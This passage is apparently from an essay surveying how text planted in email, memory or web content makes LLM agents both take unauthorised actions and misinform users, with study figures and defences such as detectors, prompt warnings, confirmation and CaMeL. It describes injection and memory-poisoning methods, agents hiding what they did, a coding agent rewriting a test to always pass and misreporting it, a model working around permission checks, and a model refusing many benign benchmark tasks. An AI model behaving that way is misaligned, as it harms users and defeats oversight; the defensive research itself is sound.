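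It is less clear whether agents make matters worse by reading the shared memory and writing back to it. When Li and colleagues stopped a team of agents running on Claude Opus 5 from reading the memory, the agents put forward about three-quarters fewer claims, but the number of false entries hardly changed (28 with reading and 27 without). The agents had mostly been endorsing falsehoods that came from outside. The memory in this test accepted every claim, so the endorsements didn't affect what got in. They might if a claim needed a certain number of supporters to be accepted, but the researchers didn't test such a rule.

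*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists messages between agents and data that agents pass to tools as channels, alongside shared memory. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers gave one agent an idea to spread, and it persuaded other agents through ordinary messages. Some of them wrote the idea into files, where it survived after their contexts were cleared. The idea did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. Such a warning may be less effective against a false bank account number, which agents would pass on in their normal work without being persuaded.

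## When one poisoning causes both an unauthorised action and misinformation

The thief's email caused two kinds of harm. The assistant sent money to an account that nobody at the company had approved, and the bookkeeper came away believing that the supplier had its money. Many attacks cause only one of these. The argument that a single piece of planted text can cause both has five premises:

1. **Entry.** The planted text enters the agent's context, either at once or later through memory.
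2. **Acceptance.** The agent accepts the text as true, or as coming from someone with authority.
3. **Power.** The agent has a tool, and permission to use it, for something that the accepted text bears on.
4. **No independent check.** Nothing tests the action against information that the attacker couldn't influence.
5. **A dependent report.** What the agent tells people rests on the same text, or hides what the agent did, and they have no other source.

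If all five conditions hold, the agent is likely to take an action that nobody with the authority to direct it has approved, and to misinform someone. Both harms depend on entry and acceptance, but the action also depends on power and the lack of a check, while the misinformation also depends on the report. An attack can therefore easily cause one harm without the other.

### Objections and counterexamples

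Agents can cause both harms even when no attacker has planted text. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested agents in procurement, finance and cybersecurity whose memories recorded who was allowed to do what. The model that wrote the memories sometimes mistook a remark by someone without authority for a change in permissions, or failed to save a genuine change. When a memory wrongly granted permission, agents took an unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the same request led to an unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

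That is strong evidence that a false belief about authority leads to action. It also means such beliefs can come from sources other than planted text, so the entry premise explains why a case is an attack more than why it is harmful. The premise fails if a spam filter catches the thief's email, or if the assistant saves the new account number but never retrieves it.

Believing a planted claim and obeying a planted order are different mistakes, though both count as acceptance. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the author of a web page has authority over what the page contains but not over the user's task, so an agent can believe a page without following instructions in it.

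Some harmful actions involve neither mistake. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, includes failures in which the agent applies a remembered rule beyond the purpose for which it was correct. Suppose the bookkeeper once told the assistant to skip confirmation for one small invoice, and the assistant now never asks for it. The assistant has lost track of what the permission covered, but it hasn't accepted anything false or obeyed a stranger. A thief who later sends an invoice benefits without having planted the rule.

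Obeying a stranger can also be nearly harmless. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger emails an instruction to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the agent complies. The agent has exceeded what Alice authorised, as the paper acknowledges, but the paper's test classes this as secure because a genuine meeting request would have disclosed the same information. If the email also gets the agent to include a private reset code, the agent fails the test, since no meeting request would have disclosed the code.

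An answer alone can leak data, as EchoLeak showed, so the power premise can hold even for an agent without a suitable tool. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) discusses another such case. A user asked a command-line program about one customer in a spreadsheet, and a planted instruction made the model include data from other rows in its answer. The Mac's terminal program interpreted part of that answer as a control code and sent out a network request containing the data, although the model hadn't called a tool. The agent's power therefore has to include anything that other software does automatically with its output.

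A poisoning causes only misinformation if an invoice assistant can read mail but cannot make payments. The assistant falsely tells the bookkeeper that a supplier has changed banks, and the bookkeeper makes the transfer. The company loses just as much money as it would if the assistant had made the transfer itself.

A person's approval of an important action may depend on what the agent tells them, which weakens the most common reply to the premise about checks, that a person approves anything important. OWASP's list for agentic applications includes "human–agent trust exploitation", which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes as abusing users' trust to get unsafe approvals or sensitive information. If the assistant says that the supplier has changed banks and asks whether to pay the new account, the bookkeeper will probably say yes. That approval relies on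 the thief's claim, so it isn't an independent check.

The approval authorises the payment only in a narrow sense, because the bookkeeper meant to pay the supplier, as with the original request. The premise clearly fails if the bookkeeper first calls the supplier on a number the company already had, or if the payment software accepts only account numbers from an approved list.

Finally, people can usually check the assistant's report against another source eventually. The bank statement shows an unfamiliar account number, and the supplier asks for its money. The false report may mislead the bookkeeper for only a few weeks, but that could be long enough for the thief to move the money where the bank can't recover it. The bookkeeper isn't misled at all if the assistant reports that it paid a new account whose number came from an email that morning. The payment is still unauthorised, but the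 bookkeeper knows enough to call the bank.

### Three ways to cause both harms

Planted text can cause the two harms in different ways, and the difference affects what happens when someone blocks the action. Here are three versions of the invoice attack.

- **A false belief leads to the action.** In the original version, the notice makes the assistant believe that the thief's account belongs to the supplier. It pays the account because of that belief, and the same belief makes its report false.
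- **The action leads to a false report.** The email instead orders the assistant to replace the supplier's account number in the company's ledger, and the assistant obeys. In a later session, the bookkeeper asks for the supplier's number. The email is no longer in the context, but the assistant reads the ledger correctly and gives the thief's number.
- **The text causes each harm separately.** The email orders the assistant to pay the thief's account and to tell the bookkeeper that the supplier has its money. The assistant could obey either order without the other.

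The table changes one condition at a time. "False answer" means that the assistant may still tell the bookkeeper something untrue.

| What changes | False belief | Altered ledger | Separate orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both harms | Both harms | Both harms |
| The email never enters the context | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The assistant doesn't believe or obey the email | Neither | Neither | Neither |
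| The assistant lacks the tool it needs | False answer about the account | Neither | False answer about the payment |
| Other software blocks the action | False answer about the account | Neither | False answer about the payment |
| The assistant accurately reports what it did and why | Unauthorised payment | Unauthorised edit | Unauthorised payment |

Blocking the unauthorised action prevents misinformation only when the action is what makes the later answer false. If the payment software rejects the thief's account, the assistant may still rely on the notice and give the thief's account number to anyone who asks. If the poisoning orders the payment and the false report separately, the assistant may still claim that it has paid the supplier. Chang and colleagues likewise note that when an attack targets both actions and content, blocking an extra action may leave the manipulated content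 in place.

Their classification of attacks makes such cases harder to count, though. One category covers attacks that change which actions an agent takes, and another covers those that change only the content, including the details given to a tool. An attack that does both goes into the first category, along with attacks that affect only actions. A planted instruction that only redirects a payment the user requested goes into the second, even though it moves money. A benchmark labelled this way therefore doesn't show how many of its attacks cause both harms.

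*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* gives the example of a help-desk agent investigating a login problem for a user called Bob. The agent reads a false claim, in a log entry from an outside address, that Bob is a verified administrator, and grants him administrator access. It then saves "Bob has admin" to memory, and a later session trusts Bob's requests because of that note. By then the note is true, and checking it against the system's settings would confirm it, because the agent changed the settings to match the false claim. But the note still falsely implies that someone entitled to give Bob this access did so.

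A false report can itself affect later sessions. In MemoryDojo, the record that Yang and colleagues pass to the memory system after each session includes the agent's final response. If an assistant's records work the same way, it may retrieve its claim to have paid the supplier when the supplier writes weeks later to ask about the money.

### Studies that measured both

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, come closest to measuring joint harm. They ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its reply hid the attack. In some scenarios, the reply also had to give the user a false account of what the agent had done.

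In one scenario, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. A comment planted among the existing reviews made the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review was up. This fits the pattern of separate orders. In another scenario, text planted in a software project's documentation led a coding agent to rewrite a test so that it would always pass. The agent told the user that this made the test more stable. The action can also cause later misinformation, because anyone who runs the test will see it pass even if the code is broken.

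The competition produced 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One can split each rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{action and passing reply}) = P(\text{action}) \times P(\text{passing reply} \mid \text{action})$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is about

$$0.16 \times 0.53 \approx 0.085$$

The model carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its reply also met the criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action far less often, and when it did, its reply met the criteria about 24% of the time. The other models' replies met the criteria at rates between these two. Models that rarely took the harmful action weren't consistently better at disclosing it. Among Anthropic's models, the more resistant ones also hid less, but of two Amazon models, the more resistant one hid more.

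These results show that one piece of planted text can cause both harms on a wide range of models, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. The participants were competing for $40,000 in prizes and were trying to cause both harms. They could see the conversation in advance, knew which action to aim for and saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt. Seven of the 41 scenarios had no test of the reply and two had no test of the action, so the overall success rates include some attempts that were tested for only one harm. All the models are at least a generation old.

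In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often a successful attack leaves no trace in the agent's answer. They tested 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Another language model judged whether each answer revealed the planted task or its effects. The table gives their results for an existing attack disguised as an urgent note from the user, with no defences in place.

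| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded with no trace in the answer | Share of successes that were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% |

The share depended heavily on the attack. Another attack, which forged conversation turns, succeeded 32.1% of the time on Llama, but the agent's answer revealed about 92% of those successes. In some of these cases, the agent probably took an unauthorised action and reported it accurately, for example by sending private data to a stranger and then saying so. We can't assume that every report was accurate, because the judge counted any mention of an attacker's account or address as disclosure.

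A hidden success isn't always joint harm either. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much they spent in March, and a planted instruction makes the agent also change the user's password. If the agent gives the correct total and doesn't mention the password, every statement in its answer is true, so the answer is misinformation only if an omission can count as misinformation. The four models are also fairly weak by current standards.

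Evidence from stronger models is limited because attacks on them succeed less often. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a compromised agent tells the user what it has done. Only one attack on the frontier models it tested succeeded. The agent sent out data and reported only that it had completed the user's task. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that a model that resists nearly every attack may still fail to disclose an attack that succeeds.

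### Separate goals in the sleeper memory study

The studies above concern attacks within one task. In a study from May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured the false beliefs and harmful actions that planted memories caused in later sessions. They called the planted memories "sleeper" memories because an entry may have no effect until a relevant conversation comes up. Each of their 700 tests paired a document with a false memory about the user. The memory was meant to change the assistant's beliefs, preferences or way of talking to the user in 500 tests, and an agent's actions in the other 200. A false preference for a brand of drink would belong to the first group, and a false claim that the user always wants exported files sent to an outside address would belong to the second.

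The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory, and how often a memory affected it later. The figures for later effects cover only requests related to the memory, and assume that the memory was in the context.

| Model | Belief or behaviour: saved | Later affected the conversation | Action: saved | Later affected the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
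| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false beliefs about ten times as often as false memories aimed at actions. (The paper's text says it saved 15 of 200 memories aimed at actions, or 7.5%, but the table gives 6.5%.) Once a memory aimed at actions was in its context, though, Claude acted on it 60% of the time, so most of its protection came from refusing to save the text.

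Claude's low average could also give false reassurance about the attacks that do work. The researchers tried some successful attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25.

Whether a saved memory came up again depended mostly on the later request. With related requests, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the false one 90% to 95% of the time for beliefs and 94% to 98% for actions. With unrelated requests, it retrieved the false one only 3% to 8% of the time for beliefs and 13% to 18% for actions.

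For the whole attack, from the document to the later effect, success rates on related requests ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for beliefs and behaviour and from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. On unrelated requests they were at most 1.0% and 5.0%. One can't reproduce these ranges exactly by multiplying the figures for each stage. For actions on GPT-5.4, the product would be

$$0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.83 \approx 0.79$$

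which is well above the 66.0% maximum. The stages used different sets of cases, since the researchers tested later effects on a sample of 400 memories. They also placed the memories in the store themselves at that stage, so that models that seldom saved anything would still provide enough cases.

None of these figures says how often one memory causes both harms, because the memories aimed at beliefs and those aimed at actions were different memories. Even if someone had tested the same memory for both effects, the separate rates wouldn't settle it. If the memory causes a false answer with probability $b$ and an unauthorised action with probability $a$, then

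$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le P(\text{both}) \le \min(a,b)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 60%, the probability that both effects occur could be anywhere from 20%, where they seldom occur together, to 60%, where one never occurs without the other.

Many of the planted memories aimed at actions probably caused both an unauthorised action and misinformation. An agent that uploads files to an outside address because of a false memory would also misinform the user if it said it had followed their usual preference. But the researchers scored only whether the agent's behaviour reflected the planted memory, not whether what it told the user was true.

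### MemGhost and silent changes to memory

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested their attack MemGhost, which uses one email. An agent reads the email while checking a mailbox, saves a false fact or preference to memory, and replies to the user without mentioning that it did so. In a new session, the user asks something to which the false memory is relevant. The attack succeeds only if the agent saved the memory, the first reply didn't reveal it and the memory affected the agent's later behaviour.

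The researchers tested 56 cases, using emails written by a model they had trained on other cases. The agents checked mail either when the user asked (foreground) or on a schedule while the user was away (background). With GPT-5.4, OpenClaw failed the full test in 87.5% of background cases and 75.0% of foreground cases. An agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 71.4% of background cases and 48.2% of foreground cases.

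These rates are probably too high for false memories in general. The researchers put the false memory from each of 200 candidate cases directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, kept only the 108 cases where it had the intended effect, and drew the 56 test cases from those. The figures mainly show how often an email can plant and hide a memory already known to work on at least that agent. The emails also started in the mailbox, so the attack never had to get past a spam filter.

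MemGhost comes close to causing both harms even before the later session. The user asked the agent to check mail, not to remember anything. The agent has general permission to keep notes, but that doesn't cover saving a stranger's false claim as fact, just as permission to pay suppliers doesn't cover paying a thief. The change to memory is therefore an unauthorised action, though a minor one until the agent relies on it. Whether the email has also caused misinformation at that point depends on whether the agent's silence can count as misinformation.

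An agent working in the background may send no message. Zhang and colleagues count this as hiding the change, but I would not ordinarily call it misinformation, because the user has no output to believe.

 

But if the user has told the agent to report anything it saves, the absence of a report falsely implies that nothing was saved.

A reply that summarises the mail but doesn't mention the new memory is closer to misinformation. Like the summary from the mail assistant that forwarded messages without saying so, it is misinformation if the user has no other way to find out. Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't routinely look through an agent's memory, which is surely true of most people, so for most users the reply is misinformation.

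Counting hidden changes also misses some misinformation. A reply that repeats the planted claim counts as revealing the attack. But if the agent presents the claim as fact, the user believes it too, and the attack has done more harm than if the agent had not mentioned it. The share of hidden changes can therefore be higher or lower than the share of replies that misinformed someone.

Some models revealed the attack in their replies. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases, but its reply hid this in only 21.4%, because it tended to include its reasoning in what the user saw. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such attacks may become harder to notice as agents learn to work without commentary.

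The clearest cases are those in which the user asks the agent what it checked and what it did. In a further foreground test, the user's request included this question. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary request.

| Agent and model | Saved the false memory when asked to report | Reply hid it | Full attack succeeded | Full attack with the ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
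| Claude Code software, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Code software, Sonnet 4.5 | 94.6% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 71.4% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 51.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 75.0% |

Asking made most of the agents disclose the change, but often didn't stop them from making it. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in about two-thirds of cases, but the full attack worked in only one of 56. This suggests that the agents' earlier silence was largely because nobody had asked, rather than because they were committed to hiding the change.

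However, the full attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13 of the 56 cases. The agent saved a stranger's false claim, left this out when the user asked what it had done, and later relied on the claim. An incomplete answer to a direct question is misinformation, so one email caused both harms in these cases.

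## Which defences stop the action, the falsehood or both

A defence can stop the payment to the thief but not the false report, or vice versa. The table shows what the main kinds of defence would do about the thief's email if each worked as intended.

| Defence | Prevents the payment? | Prevents false answers? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the email and remove it | Yes | Yes | Some genuine mail disappears too |
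| Withdraw the payment tool before the assistant reads outside mail | Yes | No | Somebody else has to pay |
| Ask the bookkeeper to confirm | Only if the bookkeeper checks elsewhere | Only if the bookkeeper checks elsewhere | Time and attention |
| Fix the plan in advance and refuse payees taken from mail | Yes | No | The assistant completes fewer tasks |
| Check text before saving it to memory | In later sessions | In later sessions | The assistant forgets some genuine changes |
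| Take account numbers only from an approved list | Yes | Only if answers use the list too | Genuine changes take longer |
| Build reports from a log of actions | No | About what the assistant did, but not about who owns the account | More detail for people to read |

### Recognising planted text

Removing the email would prevent both harms, but a program has to recognise it first. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on MPBench's memory attacks and on harmless text. The "order-like" column covers the attacks they call strong-signal, and the "fact-like" column covers the weak-signal ones.

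| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Order-like attacks caught | Fact-like attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

PromptArmor did best, probably because it uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its guard. Its overall rate flatters it a little. The figures fit together only if about three-fifths of the attacks in the test were order-like:

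$$0.6 \times 84.44\% + 0.4 \times 42.50\% \approx 67.7\%$$

An attacker who expects a filter can send only plausible facts, and then 42.50% is the relevant figure.

Retraining on memory attacks didn't help much. After retraining, PIGuard caught far more of the fact-like attacks (46.66%) but slightly fewer of the order-like ones, and it flagged 5.33% of harmless text, up from 0.33%. Adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse overall. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and not a matter of training.

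The 1% false-alarm rate also matters more than it seems, because most mail is harmless. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails and one in a thousand contains planted text. At PromptArmor's rates, the detector would catch 68 of the 100 planted emails and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 6% of flagged emails would be attacks. If the company deleted every flagged email, it would lose 1% of its genuine mail. If it asked someone to review them, that person would see mostly harmless emails and might stop looking carefully.

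### Warnings in the prompt

A simpler approach is to tell the model not to save anything that outside text asks it to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions against their sleeper memories: a simple warning in the system prompt, a warning refined by automated search, markers around outside text with a strict reminder, and the simple warning plus the markers. They also ran a second attack that adapted its wording to each defence. The table shows how often the models saved false memories about beliefs and behaviour under two of the defences.

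| Model | No defence | Refined warning | Refined warning, adapted attack | Simple warning and markers | Simple warning and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
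| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek under the adapted attack, where its table has 25.2%.)

On Kimi, the refined warning worked very well against the original attack but not against the version adapted to it, while the markers worked against both. On DeepSeek, the markers were the weaker defence. A company therefore can't choose a prompt based on results from a different model. Combining the refined warning with the markers seems the obvious next test, since none of the four versions did so.

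The adapted attack isn't a worst case either. Against DeepSeek with the markers, it was less effective than the original attack, so the search that produced it evidently didn't find the best wording.

The two kinds of warning had little effect on ordinary use, since the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. That test did not measure whether the models also missed useful information in outside text. An assistant that never forms memories from such text will fail to remember, for example, a genuine change of address that arrives by email.

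Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with detection than Dash and colleagues did. Their best scanner located planted text in documents with a score above 0.96. But these attacks all used a reusable template designed to make the assistant save something, so a scanner had a pattern to look for. It would have much less of a pattern to find in a single false sentence about a supplier's bank.

### How well current models resist

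Model makers also train their models to resist planted orders, and recent models are much better at resisting them. They publish test results in system cards, which accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 seldom failed against direct attacks in chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

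The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes a more specific figure from the card for Claude Fable 5. In coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 0.56$$

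The true chance of success in a typical scenario is probably lower, because successful attacks tend to cluster in the scenarios where a model is weak. Still, a thief can send the same company many emails, so a low success rate per attempt protects the company less than it seems to.

A test with a fixed set of attacks also gave low rates for two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tried 949 combinations of a user's task and a planted order on teams of agents without added defences. The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, but 24.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36.1% on GPT-4.1. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability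 across settings.

Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks in that benchmark when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it refused so many because it recognised a well-known test of prompt injection. If so, ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

A model that resists planted orders can still accept other text an attacker writes. A review of the system card for the next versions, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement against indirect prompt injection, but lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. A false record that the bookkeeper has already approved the new account is one such claim.

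### Taking powers away

If the model may always be fooled, the alternative is to limit what it can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Their simplest design is an agent that translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results. Text planted in the results can't affect this agent, but the agent also couldn't look up an invoice and then pay it.

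Reducing excessive agency is a milder version of the same idea. Removing the payment tool from an assistant that only summarises mail doesn't affect its work. The invoice assistant needs the tool, so the company would have to limit when the assistant can use it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* contains a computer-checked proof about agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. If the software responds to the agent's first read of untrusted text by permanently revoking every tool that a planted order could call, planted orders can't leak anything that the plan itself wouldn't have leaked. This holds for any wording of the attack, provided that each planted order makes one tool call and the user's secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

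If the plan itself has to request the lock, it must do so before the agent reads any untrusted text. In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and then gives up its ability to send messages. An order planted in the email can therefore make the agent send the secret before the lock takes effect. Locking between the email and the secret would still be too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

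An assistant with such a lock could read the mailbox and report what is due, but it could no longer pay. It might instead pay first, using account numbers already in the ledger, and read the mailbox afterwards. The paper's test doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, and according to the paper, software that blocks every tool call would pass trivially. The proof covers leaks but not actions that reveal nothing, though an assistant without a payment tool can't pay the thief.

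The model must not be able to bypass or disable the software that enforces the limit. The review of the Mythos 5.1 card mentions that, even without an attacker, the model sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task, and that in fewer than 0.01% of cases it launched other agents with the checks switched off.

### Asking a person

Human confirmation lets an assistant keep its tools, but the protection depends on what the person approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares two versions. In the first, a user, Alice, approves the mail tool for her next message. A planted instruction uses up that approval to send her private data to the attacker, and her own reply is never sent. In the second, she approves the exact message and recipient, so the software blocks anything else.

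Requiring the bookkeeper to approve the exact payment stops an instruction that secretly swaps one payment for another. It doesn't help if the bookkeeper also relies on the thief's notice, because the number on the screen will match the one in the email.

A better confirmation screen would show that the company has never paid this account, that the account number differs from last month's, and that the new number came from an email that morning. Ordinary software can fill in all of this from the payment history. The bookkeeper would still have to call the supplier to find out whether the change is genuine.

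Confirmation also becomes less reliable the more often people are asked for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. In a review of Anthropic's agent Cowork, quoted by VentureBeat, Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", says it isn't fair to tell people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate an injection. That seems right for most actions, but a change of bank account is an exception, because bookkeepers see few such changes and know what a suspicious one looks like.

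### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, tries to keep an agent useful after it has read untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models, so that the one that plans never reads anything from a stranger. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the invoice assistant, the plan might look like this:

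```
invoice = ledger.next_due()
mail    = mailbox.search(invoice.supplier)
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", mail)
bank.pay(account, invoice.amount)
```

1. The planning model, which CaMeL's developers call privileged, reads the bookkeeper's request and writes this short program. It hasn't seen any mail, and it never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the ledger and the mailbox and stores what they return.
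3. On the third line, the interpreter hands the mail to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools, and can only return a value in the format that the program expects. If the email contains an order to forward the customer list, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model that read the order can't add one.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to the account number, which CaMeL calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the number inherits its tags.
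5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses a tool call after looking at its arguments and their tags. A policy that refuses payees taken from outside mail would stop the payment.

The first three steps protect against planted orders, but only the last two protect against the thief's notice. Without a policy, the program would pay the thief even if it followed its plan perfectly.

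CaMeL doesn't prevent a falsified summary that triggers no action. Suppose the bookkeeper only wants a summary of the morning's mail. The program fetches the mail, has the quarantined model summarise it and shows the result. Planted text can make that model write anything, and no tool call breaks a policy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of CaMeL's developers, accept the same limit in their example of an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's contents arbitrarily, though it can't add a step to the program.

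So the system can refuse the wrongful payment and, a minute later, tell the bookkeeper that the supplier has changed banks.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) likewise object that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the agent tells people. They propose scanning each answer for suspicious links, commands and contradictions with the task. This would catch a planted command repeated in a summary, but it would miss a plain false statement that a supplier has changed banks, because that contains none of the three.

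CaMeL's protection makes agents considerably less useful. Tallam and Miller cite an early result in which it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, and they attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally dangerous. They propose a basic check for harmless actions such as listing calendar events, a light confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and the full checks for payments and outgoing mail. This would also reduce the number of confirmations people see. They didn't test the scheme on CaMeL.

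### What CaMeL's successors add

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the protection can fail when several agents work together, a failure they call boundary laundering. In their example, three agents all run CaMeL correctly. A user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent fetches the data from a database in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The coordinator's planning model never sees the instruction, as CaMeL intends, but the coordinator's program pastes the summary containing it into a request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and the agent emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

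Multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a separate set of data. The interpreter blocks anything in a tool's result from entering the instruction. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL.

The 12.9% comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks always failed on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding it there had a downside and no benefit that this benchmark could measure. On such a model, CaMeL would be useful for stopping attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The researchers also left out the policies, so these figures don't cover false account numbers.

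On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL cut it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and then couldn't add a step that the data showed to be necessary.

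Some of these failures could mislead people. When an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates the user had asked about, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The program that had requested the data carried on, because the planning model that wrote it never received the answer. A design that prevents unauthorised actions can therefore produce misinformation without an attacker.

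Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for whatever the screen might show. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models reach on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

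An attacker couldn't add steps to these programs but could influence which branch they took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program had a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the first, but designed attacks that could defeat each one. Branch steering works through a false claim and needs no instruction, so it is more like the thief's email than ordinary prompt injection.

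Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before any of it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a map of its possible paths and tests rules on every path. One of their rules fits the invoice assistant well:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

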